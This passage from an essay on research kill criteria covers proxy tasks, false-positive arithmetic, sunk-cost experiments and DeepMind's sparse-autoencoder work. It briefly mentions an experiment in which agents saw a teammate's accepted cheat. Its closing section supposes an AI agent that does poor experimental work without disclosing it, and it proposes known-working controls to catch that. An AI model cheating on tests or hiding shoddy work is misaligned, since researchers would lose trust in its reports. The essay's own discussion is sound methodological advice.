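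The two fit together if the proxy task produces new evidence. Google DeepMind describes the task as a validation step and suggests that it can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular intervention. Researchers can base the prediction on anything they saw while exploring, as long as they write it down before running the test and the test could prove it wrong.

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando did something similar in a project that the team supervised. They were studying why language models make up facts, using sparse autoencoders, tools that try to split a network's internal activity into separate, readable concepts. They found components that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about a person or thing. If that was right, changing those components should change the model's answers. By changing them, they could make the model invent facts where it would otherwise have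 said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in reply to simple questions.

Choosing the task late is a problem if the researcher tries several and reports only the one that worked. It is also a problem if the task reuses the examples that suggested the idea, because the idea already fits them. A researcher can avoid both problems by reporting every task tried and keeping some data unseen until the final test.

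Vaid's experiments followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. In the second experiment, agents saw a teammate's cheat together with the label that accepted it, so Vaid could not tell which of the two mattered. The third experiment separated them. Each result could suggest a new question, which had its own protocol and new data.

### Counting the projects that were dropped

A researcher with good kill criteria will try more ideas, which creates a risk that no single project reveals. Suppose that someone tries 20 directions, none of which contains a real effect, and that each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. *Statistical Inference* (2016), a set of notes on the subject, gives the formula for the chance of at least one false success in m independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of α:

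1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

If a researcher runs 20 projects, each with one independent test at the 5% level, and none of the effects are real, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one project succeeds and the researcher drops the other 19 without telling anyone, readers see only the success and assume its false-positive rate was 5%.

In practice, only some research directions contain a real effect. Suppose two of the 20 do, and the researcher has an 80% chance of detecting each effect. On average, the 20 projects will produce 1.6 true successes and 0.9 false ones, so more than a third of the successes will be false.

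Repeating each successful experiment on new data removes most of the false successes. An empty direction has a 0.25% chance of passing twice, which brings the chance of any false success among 20 empty directions back to about 5%. In the mixed case, the repeat would leave on average about 1.3 true successes and 0.05 false ones. The researcher misses some real effects, but only has to repeat the few projects that passed.

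Readers also need to know how many directions the researcher tried. Researchers disagree about how much to publish beyond this number. Nanda prefers a well-analysed negative or inconclusive result to a poorly supported positive one, and says he has had only positive feedback for publishing negative results in interpretability. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt is much less keen than most people on publishing negative results unless the researcher can explain the failure, because a single failed attempt rules out little. He adds that journals and conferences already accept negative results with a good explanation.

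The two positions partly agree, since Nanda also asks for good analysis. But an unexplained failure still matters for the count, even if it would make a poor paper. The researcher can write up the failures that have a clear cause and give the rest one line each in an appendix to the project that worked. Each line needs only the idea, the model, the time spent and the result that ended the work.

The wording of those lines should reflect how little an early stop proves. In Simon's design, nine failures in a row are enough to drop a drug, yet a drug with a 25% response rate would produce them about one time in 13. If the deception probe fails in week four, the researcher can report that this kind of probe caught 55% of lies on one model after three weeks' work. That is useful to the next person who considers the idea and leaves open whether another probe could do better.

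## Does deciding in advance help, and what does it cost?

The argument for kill criteria depends on four claims: many projects fail, researchers stay with failing projects too long, a rule written at the start makes them quit sooner, and the rule mostly ends projects that should end. Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from outside AI safety.

### How many projects have to fail

Nanda says that research projects often fail, but doesn't give a rate. Published papers can't supply one, because most failed projects never become papers.

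The argument can do without an exact figure. Suppose that a project takes 12 weeks and has a check at the end of week four. The check stops 60% of the projects that would have failed and 15% of those that would have succeeded, and each stop saves eight weeks. If p is the share of projects that would succeed, and V is the value of a success in weeks of ordinary work, the average gain from the check is

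8 × [0.6(1 − p) + 0.15p] − 0.15pV weeks.

The first part is the time saved and the second is the value of the successes lost. If half of all projects would succeed and V is 20, the check saves three weeks per project and loses results worth one and a half. The share of projects that must fail before the check is worth having depends heavily on V:

| Value of a success | The check pays if the failure rate is above |
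|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 27% |
| 60 weeks | 62% |
| 100 weeks | 74% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern is general. A check can be worthwhile even when most projects work, as long as the successes are modest. If a few successes are worth years of ordinary work, the check is worthwhile only when nearly all the other projects fail.

### Whether people stay too long

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested whether the price people had paid for a theatre season ticket affected how many plays they attended. The first 60 buyers at a university theatre were randomly assigned to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. Among the 54 who remained after the study excluded six people who had bought as couples, those who had paid in full used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone held the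 same tickets by then, so the price should have made no difference.

The result is fairly weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were significant only because Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction. They found no significant difference over the last five plays.

In another experiment, students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The plane was 90% complete when a competitor launched a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the budget to finish it. When the company hadn't spent anything yet, only 10 of 60 would have put its last $1 million into such a plane.

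This comparison exaggerates the effect of sunk costs. The first group could get a $10 million plane for about $1 million more, while the second would get only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 students said yes, but they would have had to pay the whole $10 million. Having little left to spend or do can be a good reason to continue, as it was for the researcher whose dataset and code were ready.

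In a follow-up more relevant to kill criteria, students who had already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for the others. The two planes again differed in size, and Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether optimism led people to continue or the decision to continue made them optimistic. But if spending does raise people's estimates, a researcher who waits until week ten to pick a threshold will overestimate the project's chances when picking it. Students who had taken economics courses showed the effect just as much, so knowing about sunk costs may offer little protection.

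In a related 1976 study, Barry Staw found that business students put more money into a failing investment when they felt responsible for having chosen it. Later experiments have cast doubt on this finding. FORRT's database of replications lists one mixed result and one failure in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The failure was *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), in which 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

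Drug companies provide evidence from real decisions. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which had no drugs on the market and only one or two in development. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials also test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials are much larger.

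| | Early-stage companies | Mature companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Phase II drugs that moved to Phase III within three years | 13.6% | 34.9% |

Early-stage companies with large cash reserves were the least selective. They took 75.6% of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III.

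Guedj and Scharfstein blame the managers' incentives rather than sunk costs. Managers who drop their only drug may lose the company, or at least the value of their expertise in that drug, while managers with many drugs can drop one and work on another.

Reluctance to quit probably isn't the whole explanation. The percentages imply that about eight of every 100 drugs that started at early-stage companies reached Phase III, compared with 16 at mature ones. If the early-stage companies had started with equally good drugs and merely let more through, at least as large a share should have reached Phase III. They may have had worse drugs, or been worse at choosing among them.

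A researcher with only one idea, like a company with only one drug, has no other project to move to. Stopping is easier when there is an alternative, which is a good reason to name a reserve project in the kill criterion.

None of these studies shows that AI safety researchers, on average, stay with projects too long. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* that switching problems too often is a more common mistake than switching too rarely. Nanda observes that different people need opposite advice. Someone who abandoned six projects in the past year and finished none should probably set later dates than someone who spent the year on one project that never worked.

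### What the sparse autoencoder team learned

The Google DeepMind interpretability team has described staying too long with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it worked on for much of 2024. An SAE represents a network's activity with a small number of active components, then reconstructs the activity from them. Researchers can score an SAE design by how accurately it reconstructs the activity with a given number of active components.

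The scores improved, but in the first six months the team learned little about whether SAEs made models easier to understand. According to Google DeepMind, nobody knew what a lower error meant in practice or how low it needed to be.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team then tried a task unrelated to reconstruction, which was to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a detector built from a few readable components should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

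- An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new examples.
- A detector using one SAE component could not even fit the training data.
- A detector using about 20 components fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new examples.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe that used the SAE's rebuilt version of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

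In March 2025, the team announced it was cutting back fundamental research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues did not think their own result justified this on its own, and also relied on disappointing results from other groups. They admitted it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and did not rule out returning to the subject.

The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploration, which had already revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. By December 2025, the team considered SAEs powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but recommended building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. It was still keen on SAE research aimed at a practical goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

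A kill criterion could easily have failed here. If Smith and colleagues had promised to stop unless reconstruction improved by a certain amount, the improving scores might have kept the work going. They changed their minds because of a comparison with a simple method on a useful task. They had decided what would count as a good result on that test, but had not agreed to stop without one. If the test failed, they planned to use it as a benchmark for later SAEs.

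### Whether a rule changes the decision

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments in which senior executives decided what to do about failing product launches. The executives were strongly biased towards continuing, so the researchers tested five ways to reduce the bias. It shrank little when executives got better information or when they committed at launch to decision rules they had written.

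Self-written rules had little effect in these experiments, which is a problem for kill criteria because researchers usually write their own. But *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) cites the same experiments as evidence that a stopping rule can work, as can bringing in a new person to decide. The rule that worked was therefore presumably one that the executives had not written.

Liang also cites Simonson and Staw (1992) as finding that stopping rules help. They reported that people persisted less when they had to justify how they reached a decision, and more when they had to answer for its outcome. Two later experiments, both close replications, found neither effect. A mentor who asks a researcher to explain each decision may therefore not make them more willing to stop.

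Liang's own experiments found that a rule can backfire by making people more likely to continue. In the first, 128 business students considered a new valve for car engines. Some knew that its market share had to be at least 25%, and the others had no rule. After two years, the share was 23.75%. Among the students with the rule, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those without it. In a second experiment, the rule was to end the project if the share fell below 10%, and it fell to 9.5%. Of the students with the rule, 60% continued, compared with 42.9% of the others, though the difference was only marginally significant.

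Liang's explanation is that the threshold becomes a goal, and people who have nearly reached a goal want to keep trying. The students may instead have inferred from the rule that a company willing to accept 25% might not be very worried by 23.75%. Students without the rule could only compare the result with the higher share the company had planned. Liang tested only near misses, so the result might differ for a product that fell far short.

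A deception probe that catches 68% of lies when the criterion requires 70% would be a near miss of this kind. The criterion lets a colleague decide whether to allow an extra week, but the colleague may also be tempted to continue. In Liang's first experiment, the rule had its clearest effect on students who had inherited the product from someone else. Of those given the rule, 68.8% continued, compared with 35.5% of those without it. Liang suggests showing the decision-maker the alternatives, so the colleague should see the plan for the reserve project alongside the probe's results and consider which project deserves the week.

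None of these studies involved AI researchers. Students and executives who read about an imaginary product also have less to lose than someone who has spent months on a project.

### When the criterion ends the wrong project

Even when researchers follow a kill criterion, it can do harm by ending promising work that looks bad at the time of the check. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic works with few fixed goals. In one MATS project, led by Christina Lu, the researchers began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two trying things before they found that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to represent the model's assistant character.

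This gave the researchers something to test, such as whether holding the model to that character would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for such tests from the beginning. A limit of two weeks, with one two-week extension, might have ended the project too early.

Lindsey uses objective tests, but mainly to check an insight at the end. According to Google DeepMind, his team also has the judgment and early access to new models that justify looser rules. Projects that spent two months exploring and found nothing are also less likely to appear in such accounts, so one success can't show how long researchers should explore.

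Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objects more broadly that nobody could have justified major discoveries in advance. The DeepMind authors reply that a time box forces researchers to consciously choose whether to continue, and that some of the field should explore freely.

Even if a success were worth 1,000 weeks of ordinary work, the earlier calculation would favour a check when fewer than about 3% of projects succeed, and major discoveries may well be rarer than that. But the calculation assumes that the check wrongly stops only 15% of successes. If Ngo is right, the early results of a major discovery may look no better than those of a dead end, and the check would stop both equally often. The check would then do more harm than good unless successes were very rare.

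Google DeepMind often suggests a compromise for less experienced researchers, in which they choose a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days, and then decide whether to change the task. The team worked this way when it searched Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts for strange behaviour, and found that it was much more productive once it had a goal in mind.

### The return to neurons

A field can also drop an approach too broadly. Many interpretability researchers stopped directly studying neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to untangle such mixtures.

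In 2026, several groups returned to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE components. Their co-author Jacob Steinhardt had earlier warned against rejecting an approach because one version of it failed.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model were easy to interpret. That rose to 99–100% with ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

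Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

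The revival has critics. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token (a piece of text). The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

Practical tests are also mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also lost a similar comparison at Google DeepMind, although neurons need no extra training.

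The move away from neurons was not clearly a mistake, because better models and tools may have made the approach practical only later. Shone and Dunlap, for instance, could use an AI agent to help select neurons. But much of the field gave up on neurons in general, even though the early evidence counted mainly against particular models and ways of reading neurons. Researchers who stop a project can make it easier to resume later by recording why it failed. If the deception probe failed because there were too few natural examples of lying, a better dataset would be a reason to try again.

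### When an AI agent runs the test

A test can also fail because it was run badly. If a researcher hands the experiments to an AI agent, and the agent does poor work without disclosing it, a failed experiment would be weaker evidence that the idea is wrong.

In the earlier example, ten weeks without a signal lowered the researcher's belief in a method from 50% to 20%, because a working method would have shown a signal 75% of the time. If the agent's poor work cut that chance to 50%, the same ten weeks would lower the belief only to about 33%.

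The researcher can check for this by including a method already known to work in the set the agent has to test. If the agent reports that this method failed too, the other failures it reports should not trigger the kill criterion. An agent might still test the known method well and the new one poorly, so a person should also read the code and logs before stopping the project.
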